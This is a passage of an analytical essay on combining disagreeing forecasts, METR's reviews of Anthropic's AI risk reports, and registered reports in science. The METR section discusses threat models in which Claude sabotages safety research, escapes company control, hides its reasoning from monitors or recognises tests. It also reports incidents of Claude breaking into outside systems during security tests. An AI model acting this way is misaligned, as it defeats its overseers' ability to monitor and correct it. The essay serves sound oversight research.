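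The four advisers' estimates average 69%. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the red team's estimate less weight because its instructions pushed the figure down. Leaving that estimate out raises the average to 78%. But the CIA team leader might have been too attached to the theory, and leaving out that estimate as well gives 70%. An equal average also counts the estimate from "most people" only once. Somebody has to judge how much weight each estimate deserves, and Friedman and Zeckhauser think analysts should do it before the meeting, because the president knows less than they do about the evidence and often about the advisers.

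It is also odd to include a red team's number in an average, because someone told to be sceptical may not believe the number they give. It would be better to consider the team's arguments and then ask everyone, including its members, what they now think.

The same arithmetic applies to AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the sceptics' final median probability of catastrophe was 0.12% and the other group's was 20%. Someone who finds both groups equally credible should act as if the probability were about 10%, and it would still be about 10% if the sceptics had said 0.001%. That figure may be useful to a policymaker, but it does not bring the groups closer to agreement.

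### Sharing evidence and deciding whether to wait

Averaging forecasts can give a badly wrong estimate when the forecasters know different things. In one of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns that the country has been secretly importing weapons and moves to 30%. The other learns of large unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but if each had known what the other knew, both would have given higher estimates.

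How much higher depends on whether the two discoveries are independent. If they are, we can multiply their effects on the odds. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The first analyst's discovery multiplied those odds by about 8, and the second's by about 13, so together they give odds of about 5.4 to 1 in favour of war, or 84%. The analysts therefore need to exchange evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

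That would not have helped much with Abbottabad, because the main participants had seen the same intelligence. Morell thought they disagreed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken Iraq assessments, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial evidence. To resolve the disagreement, the advisers would have had to work out whether Iraq was a good comparison, or find new evidence that both Morell and the team leader accepted as a test. Averaging their numbers would have given Obama a single figure without settling the disagreement.

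The spread between estimates is more useful when there is time to wait, because it may be a sign that more evidence would help. But it is an unreliable sign, since people can disagree widely about evidence that is never going to improve. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to state an estimate's "responsiveness", meaning how far it could move within a set period. They give three hypothetical cases, all starting from a 70% chance that bin Laden is in the compound:

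| Prospects for new evidence | Where the estimate might be in a month | Benefit of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equal chances of 60%, 70% and 80% | Smallest |
| Some | 75% chance of rising to 80%, 20% chance of falling to 50%, 5% chance of falling to zero | Moderate |
| Possibly decisive | 35% chance of certainty that he is there, 15% chance of certainty that he is not, 50% chance of no change | Largest |

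The possible future estimates average 70% in every case, by the same rule that applies to cruxes. Reporting "70%, with medium confidence" would hide how the cases differ. Obama needed to know those differences because each week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave.

### What experiments have found

None of these cases can show whether a formal challenge makes estimates more accurate, because nobody knows what the same people would have concluded without one. Experiments can make that comparison, but they use simpler problems.

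One popular technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should stop people from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they already prefer. In 2019 the psychologists Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published an experiment in which they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the technique or to work without it. The analysts' problem included statistics from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all of its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and some evidence that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

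Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami found in a related paper that analysts using the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. It helped far more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. Together, these two steps cut the average error by 61%, which is good support for Friedman and Zeckhauser's advice to combine estimates.

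Devil's advocates have done somewhat better in the laboratory. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people generally made better decisions when an expert's recommendation came with a critique than when it came alone. But sincere opposition seems to work better. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than a devil's advocate did, even when the advocate believed the position they were assigned. A devil's advocate could also lead people to think of more arguments for their original position, which might leave them more confident without making them more likely to be right.

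Hanauer and Connell cite a review by the research organisation RAND, which found that intelligence reports using structured techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than other reports. A report that discusses more outcomes is less likely to leave out the one that happens, but it may still give that outcome too low a probability.

Practitioners can reasonably reply that laboratory tasks leave out the situations in which these methods help most. In 1982 a panel of senior reviewers at the CIA, whose findings Marchio quotes, judged that devil's advocacy had a mixed record. But it thought the practice could lead analysts to examine evidence more thoroughly and notice alternative hypotheses, and could make readers more aware of the range of probabilities. Most of these benefits would not show up in a short puzzle that supplies all the hypotheses and evidence. In real work someone has to think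 of the right hypothesis first, then spend months looking for signs of it. Hanauer and Connell suggest that Israeli analysts could have war-gamed the Jericho Wall plan to find out whether Hamas could carry it out and what preparations would look like. The sentries' reports would then have meant more to the officers who received them.

This is a good argument for using the methods to generate hypotheses, but not evidence that they improve the final probabilities. Intelligence agencies could test this by randomly choosing which draft estimates go to a red team, recording the analysts' probabilities before and after, and scoring them once the outcomes are known.

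## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An AI company's risk report relies on secret evidence, so outsiders cannot fully check its conclusions, and the company is judging its own products. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked METR to review several of its reports. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but found fault with the arguments for them.

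### What the first report claimed

Anthropic wrote its first report as practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Claude would act on its own, against its makers' wishes, and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this might happen, including a model corrupting safety research, escaping the company's control and distorting decisions inside a government.

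Their argument rested on three claims: that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complicated tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing something complicated, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. The first two are about ability and the third is about motive, a distinction that became more important as the models improved.

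### How METR reviewed it

Anthropic chose METR as its outside reviewer and sent it a draft in August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff saw the full text, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact, and a draft review by an internal Anthropic team. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions they expected their assessment to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. To check the answers, they asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. They completed only one interview before publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

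METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct at least one important claim. Anthropic had answered that training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still act on them, which makes its written reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

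An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the company was overconfident about its alignment tests, partly because a model might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. METR did not think this created much risk, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

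METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could check the review before publication. They informally understood that the check was for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. In its account of the process, METR mentions no requirement that Anthropic answer objections publicly, although Anthropic addressed many of them in its revisions.

### From "very low" to "low"

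| Anthropic report | Risk considered | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot | Misaligned models | Very low, but not fully negligible | Agreed |
| February 2026 | AI automating research and development | Very low | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
| August 2026 | Misaligned models | Low | Best guess was to agree |
| August 2026 | AI automating research and development | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

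Anthropic still rated misalignment risk "very low" in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company raised the rating to "low" in an August report covering the period to 15 July. METR's reviews probably did not cause the change, because METR had accepted "very low" in 2025 and Anthropic acknowledged in August that the evidence might still support that rating.

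METR (2026) was much more critical of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed because by May it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field.

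Anthropic seems to have acted on some of METR's recommendations, though it may have had other reasons. In 2025 METR suggested putting more effort into finding and recording incidents, and sharing them with reviewers. The following summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), while assembling material for METR it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing evidence for an outsider was enough to reveal the omission, without any criticism from METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

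Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers two subjects that METR had raised in 2025. It includes tests of the company's automated monitoring, and it lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Progress is less evident on the pressure that training puts on models' written reasoning. METR had called Anthropic's plans to reduce this pressure promising, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, still described models' reasoning as exposed to grading pressure "quite a lot".

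### The same conclusion for different reasons

METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

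Anthropic's own argument had eight parts. One was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, which was similar to METR's reason. But Anthropic also argued that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

Two people can agree on today's risk and still expect very different risks from a better model. In this invented example, a company and its reviewer both put the risk at 0.02%:

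| | Company | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The model is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.1% |
| If able, it tries to | 1% | 40% |
| If it tries, the safeguards fail | 20% | 50% |
| Risk today | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Risk if the first figure rises to 80% | 0.16% | 16% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives today's risk. The company and the reviewer agree on it only because their disagreements about ability, motives and safeguards cancel out. When a new model comes out and both judge it 80% likely to be able to cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate of the risk rises eightfold and the reviewer's rises 800-fold.

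This hardly matters for a decision about the July models, because if a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, nobody needs to settle what it would do if it were stronger. But METR also relied on limited capabilities in 2025, when Anthropic could say that Opus 4 made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By July 2026, a Claude agent in the CRUX project's test was doing all the engineering for a research project lasting several days. The agent still showed poor judgment, but METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic is getting weaker, and METR's October review gives little assurance that motives or safeguards could replace it as a reason.

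A more useful review would therefore add an estimate of the risk if the models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The company and the reviewer could also state in advance which test results would make them stop relying on the argument that the models' capabilities are limited. Critics could then check the next model's results against those criteria, and neither side could quietly switch to a different argument for the same rating.

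Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should change anyone's mind. Suppose such a review would conclude "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it weren't. Someone who was 90% sure that the risk was low should then become only about 92% sure after a "low" conclusion.

### What readers never see

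In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR considered the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them, whether Anthropic had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted passages affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and mostly concerned with how Anthropic trained its models. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about differences between models, and Anthropic added some details to the public report.

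Anthropic redacted much more in November 2026. It removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

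METR's access to the private version still made a difference. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under 2 was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been defensible, but it did not show readers how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought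 the July models might have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on private judgments of this kind. An auditor can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, and wants the evidence published so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards.

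Cotra is right that a verdict without evidence does little to improve the methods. But publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the review is supposed to assess, so Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy besides protecting its profits. It could meet some of Cotra's concern by releasing the evidence after a delay, once rivals had less to gain, or by showing it to a second reviewer with a different outlook. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to more. These evaluators will help most if they examine the same claims as METR and record their views before seeing METR's.

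### Who controls the review

Anthropic still controls much of the process, although its terms have become less restrictive. For a September 2026 evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote a draft that Anthropic could review and edit, and METR then approved the final text. For the October review, Anthropic could redact anything or block publication, though it did neither. In November, it could redact non-public information. By then, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

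Anthropic can still decide what to show METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Earlier in the year, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on several companies without giving any of them the right to approve it. Even there, METR warned that the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

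Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and the two organisations' employees are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the person's work.

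METR would probably fail the independence test for a financial auditor, as Gyges says. But it does not take payment from Anthropic for these assessments, and a captured reviewer would be unlikely to criticize the February and August reports as METR did. The staffing complaint is harder to answer. The November assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and Anthropic's own staff were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

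Team B's reviewers got their places partly through people who wanted a more alarming estimate, whereas Anthropic has an interest in a reassuring one. So someone other than Anthropic should choose at least one reviewer, and the company should not be able to drop a question once the review has started. Neither change would require Anthropic to disclose more confidential information.

Reviewers also depend on employees who will speak frankly, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that look riskier. In October 2026, the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said its investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this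 and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR took place, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three also said they feared the company's statements about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company can reasonably limit what its staff share, even with a trusted evaluator, and an employee can break such a rule while raising a legitimate concern. But an employee who is unsure of the limits has good reason to say nothing, which would make interviews like METR's in 2025 much less useful as a check on a company's answers. Before a review starts, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing who may talk to whom, about what and through which channels, and publish those rules so staff can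 rely on them.

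## Registered reports in psychology and medicine

METR saw Anthropic's risk reports only after the company had drafted its conclusions. With a registered report, reviewers make their main criticisms before the study begins. Psychology journals began offering the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now do, mostly in the social sciences and neuroscience. Medical researchers rely more on a looser arrangement. They enter a trial's plan in a public registry, but no journal promises to publish the result.

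### Two rounds of review

In the first round, researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis. *Registered Reports Guidelines*, one set of reviewer instructions, asks reviewers to judge whether the question matters, whether the hypotheses are plausible, and whether another laboratory could repeat the procedure from the description. Reviewers also look for built-in checks that would reveal a botched experiment whatever the main result.

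If the plan passes, the journal gives "in-principle acceptance", a promise to publish whatever the study finds. The researchers then collect their data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, they can make only minor changes to the plan after that, and only with the editor's approval. In the second round, reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers cannot reject the article because the results are dull or because they have changed their minds about the method. The researchers may add analyses they had not planned if they label them clearly.

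| Step | What it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Reviewers assess the plan before data collection | Design faults that nobody can repair afterwards |
| Researchers commit to their hypotheses | Presenting a surprise as a prediction |
| Researchers commit to their analysis | Trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked |
| The journal promises to publish | Negative results staying in a drawer |
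| Reviewers compare the article with the plan | Changing the plan without telling readers |

These biases can be large. A researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate for each, has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. Selective publication adds to the distortion. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If half of all trials were positive, two-thirds of the published ones would be.

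### Fewer positive results

*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* summarises the best-known test of the format, a 2021 study by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens. They compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles.

The 96% is too high to be an honest success rate. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, explain why with a similar figure from sports science. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Even if every hypothesis were true, then, about a fifth of such studies should fail to support theirs. The 44% is easier to believe. If true hypotheses find support 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time, and t is the share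 that are true, then 0.8t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.44, which makes t about 52%. (This is rough, because Scheel and colleagues also counted partial support as support.)

Later comparisons found smaller gaps. Scheel and colleagues had selected their standard articles by searching psychology journals for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", which may favour articles that report a clear success. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, instead matched each of 170 registered reports to two standard articles from the same journal and period. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, used a similar method for sport and exercise science, in a study that was itself a registered report.

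| Hypotheses with full or partial support | Registered reports | Standard articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O'Mahony, average share per article | 46% | 78% |

| Hypotheses supported in sport and exercise science | Registered reports | Standard articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 54% | 79% |

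All the differences point the same way, but the sports result is weak. Tsai and colleagues found only ten registered reports, and the difference for first hypotheses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). The statistical evidence for a difference across all hypotheses looks much stronger, but the 41 hypotheses in those ten reports are not independent, since hypotheses in the same article tend to succeed or fail together.

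The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (Soderberg et al., 2021) suggests that the lower rate of positive results in registered reports is not due to the studies being worse at detecting effects. In the study, 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. About half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest were on similar topics in the same journals. The raters judged the question and methods before they read the results. Registered reports had the higher average on all 19 criteria. They did much better on the rigour of the methods and analysis, but only slightly better on novelty.

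The center promotes registered reports and its staff helped to lead the study, but the design was careful. The study's main weakness is that the blinding probably failed. O'Mahony notes that most raters correctly guessed which articles were registered reports, so some may have rated those articles higher because of their format. But registered reports kept their advantage even among raters who had said they were sceptical or neutral about the format.

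### Authors choose the format

None of these studies assigned researchers to a format at random. People who choose registered reports may be more careful anyway. They may also save the format for riskier hypotheses, since the journal will publish a failure, or for replicating findings they doubt. The cancer biology project, for example, used registered reports for all its replications. Success rates could therefore differ even if the format had no effect on how anyone analysed data.

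Differences in which hypotheses are tested could explain much of the gap, but not the 96% rate of positive results in standard articles. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would support only about 80% of them. Something is filtering or reshaping results in the standard literature, and registered reports block the most obvious ways this can happen. It is much less certain how much of the gap they cause.

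A randomised trial would help. Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, but no results seem to have appeared. Rothman (2026), in *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports*, a review of the research in psychology, still found the evidence limited and suggested that any benefits may depend on the quality of the reviewing. O'Mahony's data support that caution, since hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in standard articles, even though clear hypotheses are one of the first things reviewers should insist on.

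### Heart-disease trials before and after 2000

In medicine, *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares results from before and after 2000 in 55 large trials of drugs and supplements, mostly for heart disease, that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All the later teams had registered their trials before publication, which meant declaring the primary outcome, while none of the earlier teams had.

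Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome at the end, the success rate might have stayed close to 57%. This is good evidence that this freedom would have mattered, but it doesn't show how often researchers had used it in the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked some rival explanations. The later trials were not comparing drugs with stronger treatments, since 64% used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier trials. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the data cannot show which change was responsible,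 and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials on their list had begun before 2000, the year the registry opened, so those teams must have registered partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it did not influence which treatments they chose to test.

### When nobody checks the plan

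A registered plan does little good if researchers depart from it and readers don't notice. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study in which only 13% of medical trials reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues examined 134 preregistered articles from 2024 that stated a hypothesis. In 93 of them, the original plan contained either no hypothesis or a different one. This may explain why preregistration made little difference there: 61 of the 134 (46%) fully supported their hypothesis, compared with 608 of 1,072 other articles (57%).

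Departing from a plan is often sensible. Bennett and colleagues did so themselves when, for instance, they merged two groups of journals because one turned out to be too small. They disclosed this to readers and also published the analysis they had originally planned. Such disclosure is rare. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of its sample had kept to the plan or disclosed every change, and an earlier study of a leading psychology journal found 18%.

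Registered reports should do better, because reviewers compare the article with the plan. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues conclude that the evidence for preregistration alone is mixed and the evidence for registered reports is much clearer. But the second round of review can also miss departures from the plan. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* describes a team that followed 385 studies of both kinds. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 (16%) had fully kept to their plans. The article does not give separate figures for registered reports, so it does not show how much the extra check helps.

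The most embarrassing case involved some of the reformers. In November 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that other laboratories had replicated 16 new findings in social and behavioural science 86% of the time. Some earlier projects had reported rates of 30% to 70%, according to the news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The paper credited the high rate to preregistration, large samples and openness. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director co-wrote the paper, promoted it under the title *The reforms are working*.

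Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, then compared the paper with the project's files. In September 2024 the journal retracted it, citing among other things a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said they were preregistered. One of the critics wrote that the team had designed the project to study a different question, whether effects shrink as laboratories repeat them. The authors seem to have called the problem an embarrassing mistake, which that critic disputed.

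The retraction shows that even experts will accept a claim that a study was preregistered without opening the plan. An ordinary reviewer had asked about missing details before publication, but the journal published the paper anyway. In a registered report, someone would have had the job of comparing the claim with the plan. The retraction doesn't show that preregistration is useless, since the study could not have tested that properly.

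### Whose conclusions change

Registered reports change what journals publish, but there is very little evidence on whether they change what researchers believe. None of these comparisons recorded what authors believed before and after their studies. An author whose hypothesis fails has to report the failure but can still explain it away, as Kahneman and Treisman did with each other's experiments.

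Readers may not give the format much credit either. O'Mahony cites a large study in which members of the public found registered reports no more believable than other articles. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who helped the journal investigate the Protzko paper, became more critical of reform in general. She wrote in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she had gone from tolerating such practices to thinking "this is not helpful".

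Large medical trials can change what people do. One trial on Kaplan and Irvin's list found that a common hormone treatment for older women did more harm than good to the heart, and far fewer women took it afterwards. They cite an economic analysis that estimated a return of about $140 for each dollar spent on the trial. However, the trial's size and the seriousness of the harm probably persuaded doctors more than its registration did.

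Registered reports could do more to change minds if authors said beforehand what each result would mean. Journal of Consumer Research (2026) comes close to requiring this in its guidance, which tells authors to explain "precisely how the results will be interpreted and mapped to conclusions". A forecaster's equivalent would be a rule for turning new evidence into a new probability.

### What a forecaster could register

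A long-range forecast cannot become a registered report in the ordinary sense, because no experiment will settle by next year whether AI transforms the world by 2040. But a forecaster could register much of what goes into the forecast, since it already exists on the day the forecast is made.

| Part of the forecast | What to register | What registration cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The exact version, and the past trends it should reproduce | Whether the model leaves out something important |
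| Inputs | Every value, with its data source or an admission that it is a guess | Whether the guesses are good |
| Resolution criteria | The test for each milestone, and who applies it | Whether these are the milestones that matter |
| Update rule | How far particular results would move the forecast | What to do about evidence nobody foresaw |

First-round reviewers could have supplied the backcast missing from the *AI 2027* timelines model. A list of inputs and their sources would also have made it obvious that Lifland and Jurkovic had entered some dates by hand. To write resolution criteria, the two teams that wrote the joint essay would have had to decide in advance whether a mathematical proof counted as a scientific discovery.

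Registration would also show why a forecast moved. Suppose that a registered model gives a median of 2031. A year later, the forecaster runs the same code on new data and gets 2029, then runs an improved version and gets 2032. The new data moved the forecast two years earlier, and the changes to the model moved it three years later. Reporting only the last figure would suggest that the year's events had moved the forecast one year later. With both figures reported, critics could concentrate on the changes to the model.

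In an invented example of a simple update rule, a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and names an early sign to look for by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the milestone will arrive on time, and a 30% chance if it won't. The overall chance of the sign is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. If the sign appears, the forecast should rise to 0.32/0.5 = 64%. If it doesn't, the forecast should fall to 0.08/0.5 = 16%.

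Suppose the sign appears and the forecaster announces 45%. They may have a good reason, such as a new law that will slow everything down, and the rule should not force anyone to publish a number they don't believe. The forecaster can depart from the rule if they label the departure, just as a registered report can include an unplanned analysis if it is labeled. Readers can then see that 19 percentage points need explaining. Without the rule, a rise from 40% to 45% would have looked like a reasonable response to the evidence.

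The largest difference from a laboratory study is that forecasters already know much of their data. Anyone building a model of AI progress has seen the past trend, and can run the code in seconds and adjust an input if the forecast date looks wrong. Registration cannot undo that knowledge. One way to limit the problem is to estimate inputs before checking their effect on the forecast, as Lifland later did for how much easier each doubling gets. Another is what O'Mahony calls results-blind review, in which reviewers are not shown results that the authors already know. Reviewers would assess a forecast's method and inputs before seeing the code or the date. This would stop them from going easy on a model because they liked its answer, but the author could still have tuned the model to produce that answer.

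The first round of review often takes several months, which is a practical difficulty because the AI Futures Project updates its forecasts about every quarter. During the covid pandemic, some journals recruited reviewers who aimed to finish that round in a week, so a short document could be reviewed faster. Reviewing the full model once and then only the changes would also make sense.

An independent party should hold the registered version and publish each update on schedule, whichever way the forecast moves, because a forecaster may be tempted to skip an awkward update. This would replace the journal's promise to publish. One possible venue is the Lifecycle Journal, which the Center for Open Science has been testing since 2025. The journal, which the Center describes in *Strengthening the Foundations for Trustworthy, Open Research*, evaluates research at every stage from the plan to the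 results.

A registered forecast would still record only one side's expectations. If a critic also registered a probability and an update rule for the same sign, the forecaster and the critic would have in place most of what opponents agree on before a joint test. Readers could then work out in advance whether the result should bring the two closer together.

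## Measurements that moved AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Hardly any AI forecasters have registered update rules like that, but several moved their dates by a year or more in 2025 and 2026 after METR published new measurements. Most of these measurements concerned how much AI helps people who write software or build AI, which is relevant to estimating when AI could do that work without them.

### The trial that found a slowdown

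*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools on. It collected forecasts beforehand and asked the programmers afterwards how much AI had helped.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | As a speedup |
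|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

Every group got the direction wrong, and the developers still had it wrong after doing the work. This is a reason to be careful with later evidence from inside AI companies, because much of it is employees' estimates of their own speedup.

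METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. But METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the data an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect. Participants had to do some of their work without AI, and people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

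Suppose AI makes five programmers twice as fast and another five only 1.1 times as fast, so the average speedup is 1.55x. If four of the first five stay out of the study because they refuse to work without AI, the average among the remaining six is 1.25x. METR thought this kind of selection made its own figures too low.

The original trial probably moved a forecaster, since Lifland gave "downlift" as one reason for moving an AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in the summer of 2025. Progress on other measures was also less dramatic than some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically. But Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August, and AI had not reached it.

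Lifland has since moved back to earlier dates. The trial was good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected experienced programmers on familiar code. It gave very little information about how fast the tools would improve, which matters much more for when AI automates coding. If AI research is automated in 2027, the trial will have moved Lifland's forecast in the wrong direction, even though its measurement was sound.

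### Faster time horizons in early 2026

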